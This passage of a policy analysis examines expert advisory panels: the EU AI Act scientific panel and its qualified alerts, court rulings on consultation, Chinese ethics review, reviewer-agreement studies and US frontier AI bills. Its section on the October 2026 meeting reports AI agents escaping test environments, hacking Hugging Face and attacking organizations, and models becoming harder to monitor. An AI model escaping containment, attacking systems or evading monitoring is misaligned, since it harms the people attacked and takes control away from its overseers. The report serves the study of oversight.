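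*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their term, from working for an AI company or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare their interests, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The rule on contracts leaves room for judgment, because outside evaluators often need an agreement with a company to get access to its models, and someone has to decide whether that agreement could affect their independence.

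Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the panel most needed people with that kind of experience. He blamed national governments for pressing the Commission to accept quotas. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of those countries should normally have a member if a qualified person applies. Zenner doubted that the smallest countries could all supply a specialist in advanced AI. The Commission chose 11 of the 60 members from other countries, one fewer than the maximum.

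The rules protect the panel from AI companies better than from the Commission, which chooses the members and decides who works on each task. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. He therefore holds a post inside an office that the panel may have to disagree with.

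However, the regulation lets the Commission dismiss members only on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality. It must fill the vacancy from a reserve list of qualified applicants or through a new public call. Replacing the whole panel at once, as Kennedy did with ACIP, would be hard, though the Commission could decline to renew members' terms.

### How a qualified alert works

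*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) summarizes the panel's tasks listed in Article 68 of the AI Act. The panel helps develop tests of what models can do, supports national authorities that ask for help, and advises on which models pose a "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model may pose such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

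The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Article 90 and the 2025 regulation set out the procedure:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time. They need reason to suspect that the model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the text of the article on ai-act-law.eu.
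2. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Members can include information they gathered themselves, under the third paragraph of *Article 90*.
3. A majority of all the panel's members must vote for the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however few people take part.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.
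5. If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. It can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. Three panel members must advise the Commission on the measure.
6. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The AI Office must consider every alert, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed one. This looks like an oversight, because the office must give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's own request for information. It is also unclear whether the public would hear of an alert. The panel's secretariat must publish "opinions or recommendations," with exceptions for confidential material, but the rule does not mention alerts.

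The panel may find it harder to get evidence than votes. It can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but only if a third of its members agree and the AI Office considers the request necessary and proportionate. The office again has two weeks to decide. Only the three members assigned to the task may then read the documents, so 31 people might have to vote on an alert when 28 of them haven't seen the evidence.

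An alert that depends on such documents could easily take more than a month, since the developer also needs time to reply and the members need time to vote. The regulation has no faster track for emergencies. The panel's rules can allow votes by "silence procedure," in which a proposal passes unless someone objects. This might save a few days. Members aren't paid for work on an alert they start themselves, because the Commission pays only for tasks the AI Office requests.

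From August 2025 the AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the AI Office had to wait another year for its full investigative powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that gap. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into the gap.

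### Which decisions require consultation

The table covers the main decisions about general-purpose models under Articles 51, 52 and 90 to 93.

| Decision | Whom the Commission must consult or inform | The panel's role |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a model as a systemic risk because of the computing power used in training (Articles 51 and 52) | Nobody, but the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks | None required |
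| Change the computing threshold (Article 51) | Must consult experts chosen by national governments | None required |
| Designate another model as a systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52) | Nobody | An alert can prompt the decision |
| Demand information from a developer (Article 91) | Nobody | The panel can ask the Commission to make the demand |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Must consult the AI Board | An alert can prompt the evaluation, and members can carry it out |
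| Ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Nobody | None required |
| Take any measure under Articles 91 to 93 in response to an alert (Article 90) | Must inform the AI Board first | Three members must advise |

When the AI Office acts on its own initiative, it must consult the member states before it evaluates a model but need not consult the scientific panel. Article 92 of the act allows it to evaluate a model "after consulting the Board", which is made up of member state representatives, and contains no similar phrase about the panel.

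The panel can turn optional consultation into mandatory consultation by issuing an alert, because three of its members must advise the Commission in any evaluation that follows. The effect is limited because the secretariat, which the Commission runs, picks the three members in consultation with the panel's chair, and the regulation does not require the Commission to respond to their advice.

The AI Board's members represent governments, so it is no substitute for an expert panel. It also meets rarely. When it met on November 18, 2026, it expected its next meeting to be in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). If the AI Office wanted to evaluate a model in January, it would presumably have to consult the board in writing.

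The lack of a duty to consult under Article 93 matters more, because a withdrawal can take a product away from millions of people, while an evaluation gathers evidence. The Commission can request a withdrawal without consulting either the board or the panel. It must hear the developer, which gets at least ten working days to respond under Article 94 unless the matter is too urgent. EU law is stricter about high-risk medical devices, where a panel of specialists must at least receive the file.

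### The October 2026 meeting on loss of control

The panel's first real test came when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from testing environments. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organizations during testing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

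Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called a special meeting of the panel on October 9. It discussed these incidents, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

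The panel then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed this at its October meeting, so that discussion may have influenced the questions.

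The consultation was optional and came at a useful stage, before the AI Office had committed itself to a conclusion. The office needed better information. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the public record doesn't show which questions came from the panel, or whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway.

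No qualified alert has become public. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to November 23 does not mention one, but that is weak evidence that none was issued if alerts can remain confidential. Members may have seen little need for one because the AI Office was already investigating. Still, an alert would have given the office a deadline and guaranteed three members a role in any measure that followed.

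The panel was also still getting organized. Its members first met in person on November 23, almost six months after their appointment, and spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their first work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents at all, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Some lawyers think the act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. The companies could reasonably reply that nobody had placed the model on the market. The Commission might have a stronger argument that the companies failed to assess risks during internal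 research, a possibility Bloomberg's sources mention.

Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The AI Office had sent its first such requests in August, less than a month after gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the models itself. The AI Act would require it to consult the AI Board first, but not the panel if there had been no alert.

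Uuk describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, because the act's most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. The panel can do little of that checking, because it can see confidential documents only with the AI Office's consent.

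### Two older judgments on scientific advice

The AI Act's text may not settle when the Commission must consult experts. In *Angelopharm* (C-212/91, 1994), the Court of Justice considered a Commission ban on a substance used in cosmetics. The Commission had imposed the ban without consulting the EU's scientific committee on cosmetics, and EU law did not make clear whether it had to.

The judges held that consulting the scientific committee was mandatory. Rules on cosmetics depended on complex scientific assessments, which neither the Commission nor a committee of national representatives could carry out alone. The scientific committee existed to make sure the rules were scientifically accurate. Because the Commission had not consulted it, the judges declared the ban on the substance invalid.

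Assessing a frontier AI model is at least as complex as assessing a cosmetic ingredient, and the AI Board, like the committee in *Angelopharm*, consists of national representatives. If the Commission withdrew a model based on its own reading of disputed evidence, the developer would probably cite *Angelopharm*.

But the cosmetics law was ambiguous, whereas the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult a named body before an evaluation, and lawmakers chose not to add a similar duty to consult the panel. The AI Office also employs technical staff and can hire independent experts to evaluate a model, so it has other sources of scientific expertise. *Angelopharm* is therefore unlikely to mean that every request for information made without the panel's advice is unlawful. It is more relevant to a withdrawal, especially one that no independent evaluation supports.

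*Alpharma* may be a better guide because it concerned a law that left consultation optional. The judges in that case required institutions that did not consult their committee to provide an alternative guarantee of objectivity, and a court could accept an evaluation by independent experts as that guarantee.

*Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance decided on the same day in 2002, concerned a decision made after experts had given their advice. The EU had banned virginiamycin, another feed antibiotic, for fear that it would make bacteria resistant to important human medicines. Its scientific committee had reviewed the evidence from Denmark and found no immediate risk to public health.

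The judges upheld the ban. They accepted that the institutions could reject the committee's conclusion, partly because scientists have no democratic mandate or political responsibility. But the institutions had to explain why, with reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion. They could base those reasons on other evidence of similar quality or on parts of the opinion itself.

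The AI rules don't require the Commission to explain a departure from the panel's advice, but *Pfizer* could fill that gap. Suppose the panel issues an alert about a model and the three assigned members recommend new safeguards, but the Commission asks for a full withdrawal. The developer could argue that the Commission must answer the experts on scientific grounds, and a sentence about public safety would probably not be enough.

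Both judgments help companies that face a restriction more than people who want one. Angelopharm and Pfizer each went to court to defend a product. If the AI Office closes an alert and leaves a dangerous model on the market, it is hard to see who could successfully sue, because the panel is an advisory body and members of the public can rarely challenge the Commission's decisions directly in the EU courts. By December 2026 the Commission had not announced any measure against a model that a developer could challenge, so the courts are also unlikely to settle the matter soon.

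### China's expert re-examination

The EU expects companies to bring in outside experts. Virkkunen told reporters that developers must have them test very capable models. The detailed commitment is in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. China's rules also make the organization doing the work responsible, but they cover research as well as finished products, and the government organizes the experts.

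China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* in 2023, which took effect that December. A university, company or hospital first has its own ethics committee review a project. If the project is on a national list, the organization must then ask a local authority or the ministry responsible for its industry to arrange a re-examination by at least five experts. Members of the organization's committee may not take part.

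Most of the list concerns biology and medicine, but three items cover AI:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly influence people's behavior, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

The second item could cover a chatbot with millions of users, depending on how officials interpret it. None of the three mentions computing power or the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so hacking ability alone would not put a model like Mythos 5 on the list. The organization first judges for itself whether its project qualifies, much as the owner of an American reactor does when it changes the plant.

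The authority should normally return the experts' opinion within 30 days, and the ethics committee must base its decision on that opinion. This gives the experts much more power than Europe's panel has. The ethics committee must also check on the project at least every six months. A major change in the risks requires another review and re-examination, a rule that American gene therapy trials lacked when Jesse Gelsinger died.

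In a public emergency, an ethics committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours, including the time the experts need. The procedure is meant for urgent research, such as work on a treatment during an epidemic. It would not help officials decide whether to suspend an AI model already in use. Nor could a developer use it just because a competitor was about to release a new model.

A project can skip the re-examination if the government already controls that kind of work through a license or similar measure and makes ethical compliance a condition. This avoids duplicate reviews, but it may also exempt some of the most widely used AI systems. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public often have to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. These requirements could qualify them for the exemption, depending on how much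 weight the regulator gives to ethics.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft ethics rules specifically for AI. The draft kept the 72-hour emergency procedure and the requirement that experts re-examine listed types of work.

China's re-examination system is hard to evaluate from outside. Organizations have to register listed projects on a national platform, but the 2023 rules do not require anyone to publish the experts' opinions. Without those opinions, outsiders can't tell how often experts reject projects or ask for changes, or whether experts in different provinces treat similar projects alike. Europe's single panel should largely avoid inconsistency of this kind.

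## Do expert panels make decisions more consistent?

Even a single panel like Europe's might have given different advice with different members. Some of the clearest evidence on whether separate panels reach the same judgment comes from science, where different groups of experts have judged the same papers and grant applications.

### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly picked about 10% of the submissions and had two separate committees review each one. They published a fuller analysis in 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling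 the committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing the reviews | left out | 118 |
| The committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Splits expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |

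The committees did better than chance, but not by much. The 2021 rate also looks slightly better than it should because the 118 withdrawn papers were counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

Many of the splits were close calls. The 2021 chairs had asked the people who recommended decisions to mark papers that could go either way, and counting splits on those papers as agreement lowers the split rate to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still disagreed. In some cases one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. This is the most worrying kind of split for a regulator, because it means one panel missed a hazard rather than judged it differently.

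Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' personal opinions. After they corrected for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, about half of the variation in scores came from views that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Scores had no relation to later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

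### Grant applications

The results for research grants vary more. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 NIH applications and found no agreement in the scores or written critiques. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

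This probably makes reviewers look less consistent than they are, because NIH eventually funded all 25 projects, so the reviewers were trying to separate good applications from other good ones. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined 72 applications to a different program, each reviewed by three people. Agreement across all the applications was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower among the best applications alone, sometimes zero. The selection effect can therefore distort measures of agreement as well as comparisons of outcomes, because a panel that sees only difficult, similar cases will seem unable to agree.

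*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis covering 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, found a more moderate result. Reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually regard as good. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from the habits of particular reviewers, so replacing the most erratic ones would achieve little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help more, though they think the gains would be small.

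Reviewers for some funders agree even more closely. In the EU's Marie Curie program, three experts scored each of 24,897 proposals, and their scores typically differed from the average by about 5 points out of 100 (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*). But if many proposals have similar scores, a few points can decide which ones are funded.

### What discussion does

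Most regulatory panels discuss a case before they vote, which might reduce these differences. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Your comments are meaner than your score* with four mock NIH panels. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and gave the panels overlapping sets from a pool of 25 applications. Three members of a panel scored each application beforehand, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its set. The setup closely resembles that of the 2018 study, and both papers may draw on the same meetings, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

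The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Discussion raised the average within a panel from 0.09 to 0.67, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Members of each panel had reached a common view, but that view differed from panel to panel.

One application, which the researchers called Molloy, shows how this can happen. It started with an average score of 3 in two of the panels, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, the three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chairperson then remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to 5. The other panel's reviewers ended at 3.

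Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels is uncertain. But Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't make the results more reliable there either. A panel's unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because its members may have agreed for reasons that would not have come up in another panel.

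### How far this applies to risk

NeurIPS differs too much from regulatory review to conclude that half of FDA's panel recommendations would change with different members. Papers at NeurIPS compete for limited places, and reviewers also judge how interesting they are, while a regulator asks whether a product meets a standard. When a reactor panel asks whether water with too little boron could restart a reactor, the question has a physical answer, and the panel can draw on months of work by the agency's staff.

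In other ways, the comparison may make regulatory panels look more consistent than they are. Agencies tend to send them borderline cases, on which experts seem to agree least. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that grant panels rank applications poorly in the range where funders usually set the cutoff. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and that greater expertise made no difference. Drug and vaccine panels also have to weigh benefits against harms, which experts may do differently even when they accept the same facts.

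Medicine offers a closer parallel. Panels using a method from RAND, a research organization, rate from 1 to 9 whether doctors should perform a procedure. A middling score means the panel is uncertain. If some members rate the procedure very low and others very high, the panel can record a disagreement rather than just average the scores. A regulator could use the same format to learn whether a middling opinion reflects shared uncertainty or disagreement. Researchers have studied the reliability of RAND-method panels more than that of other kinds, according to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*.

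### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

The simplest remedy for disagreement is to ask more experts. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimated that the average score from three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

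Averaging works because one reviewer's excessive caution partly cancels another's excessive optimism. It works less well if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose that each of *n* panel members estimates how dangerous a product is. Each member's error has a standard deviation of *s*, which measures its typical size, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the panel's average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

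s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the errors, which has *n* terms of *s²*, one for each error, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs²*, two for each pair of errors. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n²*.

The table shows the standard deviation of the average when *s* is 1. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration.

| Members | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.3) |
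|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from 9 to 25 members reduces its typical error by only about 7%. A panel of four experts with unrelated errors would have half the typical error of a single expert, which is lower than a panel of any size could achieve with that correlation. An agency therefore gains more from choosing members who are likely to make different mistakes than from adding members.

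Shared errors often start with the briefing papers. If agency staff leave out an important study, every member may overlook it. The wording of the question can also push members the same way, a possibility Daval and colleagues raise about FDA votes. Members may miss the same problems because they trained in the same field or worked for the same companies. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that very high agreement can mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

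Shared error can make panels look either more or less consistent, depending on its source. Suppose two panels of 25 have the correlation of 0.3. If the shared part of the error comes entirely from briefing papers that both panels read, their averages will typically differ by only 0.24, although each is typically wrong by 0.57. If it comes entirely from what happens inside each panel, such as a remark by the chairperson, the averages will typically differ by 0.81. The panels are equally accurate in both cases, but they would look far more consistent in the first case in an experiment like those at NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by their number of references, and so agree but are both wrong.

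An agency can reduce errors that every panel would share by seeking outside evidence and a second opinion on the wording of the question put to the panel. It can limit the influence of one forceful member by collecting written judgments before the discussion starts and publishing them alongside the final vote.

### Voting order

Until 2007, members of FDA panels voted one after another, so later voters knew how earlier members had voted. FDA then switched to simultaneous voting because of concerns that members were following each other. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%.

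Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often members had voted against their own judgment. An earlier version of their study, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), describes a dataset of more than ten thousand votes. They estimated that about half of the members were willing to go against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Members did so in only about 9% of the sequential votes, presumably because the earlier votes often matched what they thought.

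These figures come from a statistical model, since nobody can observe a member's private opinion. The fall in unanimity may also have other causes. Congress passed the refer-or-explain rule for new drugs in the same year, which could have changed the mix of cases that panels saw. Still, if 9% is roughly right, some panels with close votes might have given different advice if someone else had voted first.

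Simultaneous voting doesn't stop members from influencing each other during the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in sequence or all at once. This is puzzling because herding should make late voters join the majority. The result may be partly because the study included only split votes, which leaves out any vote in which all members followed the first few speakers.

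The choice of members also matters. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, members who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians had about 2.5 times doctors' odds of voting against approval. Members who had attended more meetings were also more likely to vote against. Because the FDA relies heavily on temporary members, a company's prospects may depend partly on who is available on the day of the meeting.

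### Conflicts of interest

There is only weak evidence that members with financial ties to drug companies vote for approval more often. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to favor approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. Members' votes were more strongly linked to other characteristics, such as their level of expertise.

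One possible reason is that a specialist with many industry contacts may also know a drug's weaknesses or have ties to its competitors. The study does not show that conflicts are harmless. Companies tend to work with leading experts, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the expertise. Votes also don't record what a member said to sway the others.

Whether panel members' conflicts of interest favor the same side matters more for consistency than how many conflicts they have. Biases from ties to many rival companies might partly cancel out. But if most members depend on the same industry, they may share a bias that enlarging the panel would not remove. Such a panel could be very consistent because it would lean the same way each time.

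### What a duty would add

These studies measure how panels behave, but none compares an agency that must consult a panel with one that may choose. FDA's high rate of agreement with its panels can't substitute for that evidence, and neither can a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed drugs, because FDA chooses which drugs its panels review. Forrest and colleagues interpret the decline in FDA's panel meetings as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it asks for advice.

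NeurIPS 2021 provides a clue about optional referral, because its reviewers could flag papers for a separate ethics review. Among the papers that went to two committees, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a paper got an ethics review therefore depended heavily on who read it. The flags were not entirely random, since random picks would probably have produced one paper in common or none. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the low overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

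The best argument for a duty to consult may be that it can remove one source of inconsistency. Optional consultation relies on two unreliable judgments, the official's about whether to ask and the panel's about what to answer. A duty doesn't make the panel's judgment more reliable, but it removes the official's if the trigger is easy to check, such as whether a drug contains a new active ingredient. It helps much less if somebody has to judge whether an issue is "novel or noteworthy."

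A direct test would randomly assign each file to mandatory or optional consultation. Two separate teams of officials would decide each file, and each team that consulted would get its own panel. Researchers would then compare how often the two teams reached different decisions under each rule. They would have to count every file, including those decided without a panel, because leaving those out would bring back the selection effect.

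If teams disagreed on 25% of cases under the optional rule and 15% under the duty to consult, the experiment would need about 250 files under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At FDA's 2025 rate of 46 novel drugs a year, collecting enough live cases would take more than a decade. Using old files with the names removed would be more practical, much like the mock grant panels. Officials might behave differently when nothing is at stake, but the experiment could still show whether separate teams agree more often on the same case under the duty.

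A separate study would have to cover the other two meanings of consistency, equal treatment and reasoned change. To test equal treatment, specialists who don't know the outcomes could pair similar past cases, and researchers could check whether each pair got the same decision. To test reasoned change, researchers could review an agency's reversals before and after a change in the duty to consult experts and record whether new evidence or a stated reason explained each one.

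### The cases compared

In the table, "measured" means researchers tested the point systematically. "Inferred" means it follows from the rules, a court's findings or a few examples, and "unknown" means the available evidence doesn't settle it.

| Case | Equal treatment | Repeatability | Reasoned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and grants | Unknown | Measured: better than chance for papers, from none to good for grants | Unknown |
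| EU appetite suppressants | Inferred: good, since related drugs got the same result | Unknown | Inferred: poor, since the test changed without new evidence |
| US reactors | Inferred: every new application gets a review, but its depth varies | Unknown | Inferred: public letters help, but the NRC need not answer them |
| New US drugs | Inferred: doubtful, since FDA waited for more results on one cancer drug but not on two others | Unknown | Inferred: weak, since FDA rarely explains departures |
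| US medical devices | Inferred: depends on staff applying the first panel's standard to later devices | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU medical devices | Inferred: a shared panel should help | Unknown | Inferred: certifiers must justify departures |
| US gene therapy trials | Inferred: probably worse after local boards began to decide on referral | Measured for local ethics boards, which sometimes disagreed about identical protocols; unknown for the RAC | Inferred: poor in the Gelsinger trial, where nobody told the panel about the return to the liver |
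| US vaccines | Inferred: mixed, since two panels differed on boosters for the same workers but answered different questions | Unknown | Inferred: good for the 2021 Johnson & Johnson pause, poor for the January 2026 schedule |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown: Commerce published no comparison with other models | Unknown | Inferred: partial, since a new safeguard came before the reversal but the test results are secret |
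| EU AI panel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: no alert or measure against a model is public |
| China's AI re-examination | Unknown: the rules don't require anyone to publish the opinions | Unknown | Inferred: a major change in risk requires a new review |

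## How a duty to consult could work when frontier models appear every few weeks

In 2026 US lawmakers and AI companies proposed many ways to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The most detailed bills would have outsiders test these models or audit the companies that build them. But these bills would not require the government to consult an expert panel before it restricts a model, as Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. A duty to consult could probably work even at the current pace, but only if the panel skipped most releases.

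### Testing, evaluation and advice

Plans for AI oversight tend to mix three activities. Developers test their own models before release; they know the models best, but they also want to sell them. Government laboratories or outside auditors evaluate models and companies, which produces evidence that the developer doesn't control. Expert panels advise the regulator on how to respond to that evidence, for example whether an alarming result justifies a shutdown or only a narrower restriction.

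A law can require plenty of testing and still let an official restrict a model without independent advice, as apparently happened with Fable 5.

Even groups that want strict regulation mostly ask for evaluation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies called for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but did not ask that the government consult outside experts before using its new powers.

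### What the proposals would require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and has government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since rules written too early may be ineffective and rules written too late may leave people exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

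Under Virginia Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each model at least 21 days before release. That access would include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts. The board would work out how to test for dangerous capabilities and recommend good practices, but its duties would not include advising on individual models. In that respect it resembles FDA's committee on digital health.

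In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the AI companies and backed by the government. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. TechCentral reports that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. Because these experts would decide rather than advise, the plan is closer to a new regulator than to a duty to consult.

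Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Commerce could then stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an interest in this limit because Commerce shut its models out of the market in June without going to court. A judge would be an independent check on the government, but few judges can assess a hacking test, so the ruling would depend heavily on each side's experts.

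The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte and cosponsored by Lori Trahan, describes the fullest system. Developers' duties would grow with their size. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would publish a report on each new or substantially changed model. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed verification organization to assess how well they control catastrophic risks, with a report at least every six months.

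Under the act, the expert panels' only job is to advise an under secretary of commerce on whether to grant or revoke the verification organizations' licenses. The experts would have no guaranteed say when the government restricts a model.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who could stop a dangerous model | Outside experts' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | The National Security Agency | No new power to ban one | Help design the tests |
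| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organizations | The secretary of commerce | Advise on the organizations' licenses |
| Hassabis's plan | The standards body | The standards body, once its tests become mandatory | Hold a majority on its board |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Evaluate developers and report imminent dangers |

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

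The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, he or she would have to issue a final order with a written finding. If the department had published relevant test methods, it would also have to apply them and include the results. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. At each stage, the secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints and can overrule.

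This would clearly improve on the Fable 5 restriction letter, which had no expiry date. Each order would have to state what would end it, and a developer that asked Commerce to lift an order would get an answer within 14 days. The government also could not use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still avoid that limit by citing a different reason, such as the danger of helping a foreign military.

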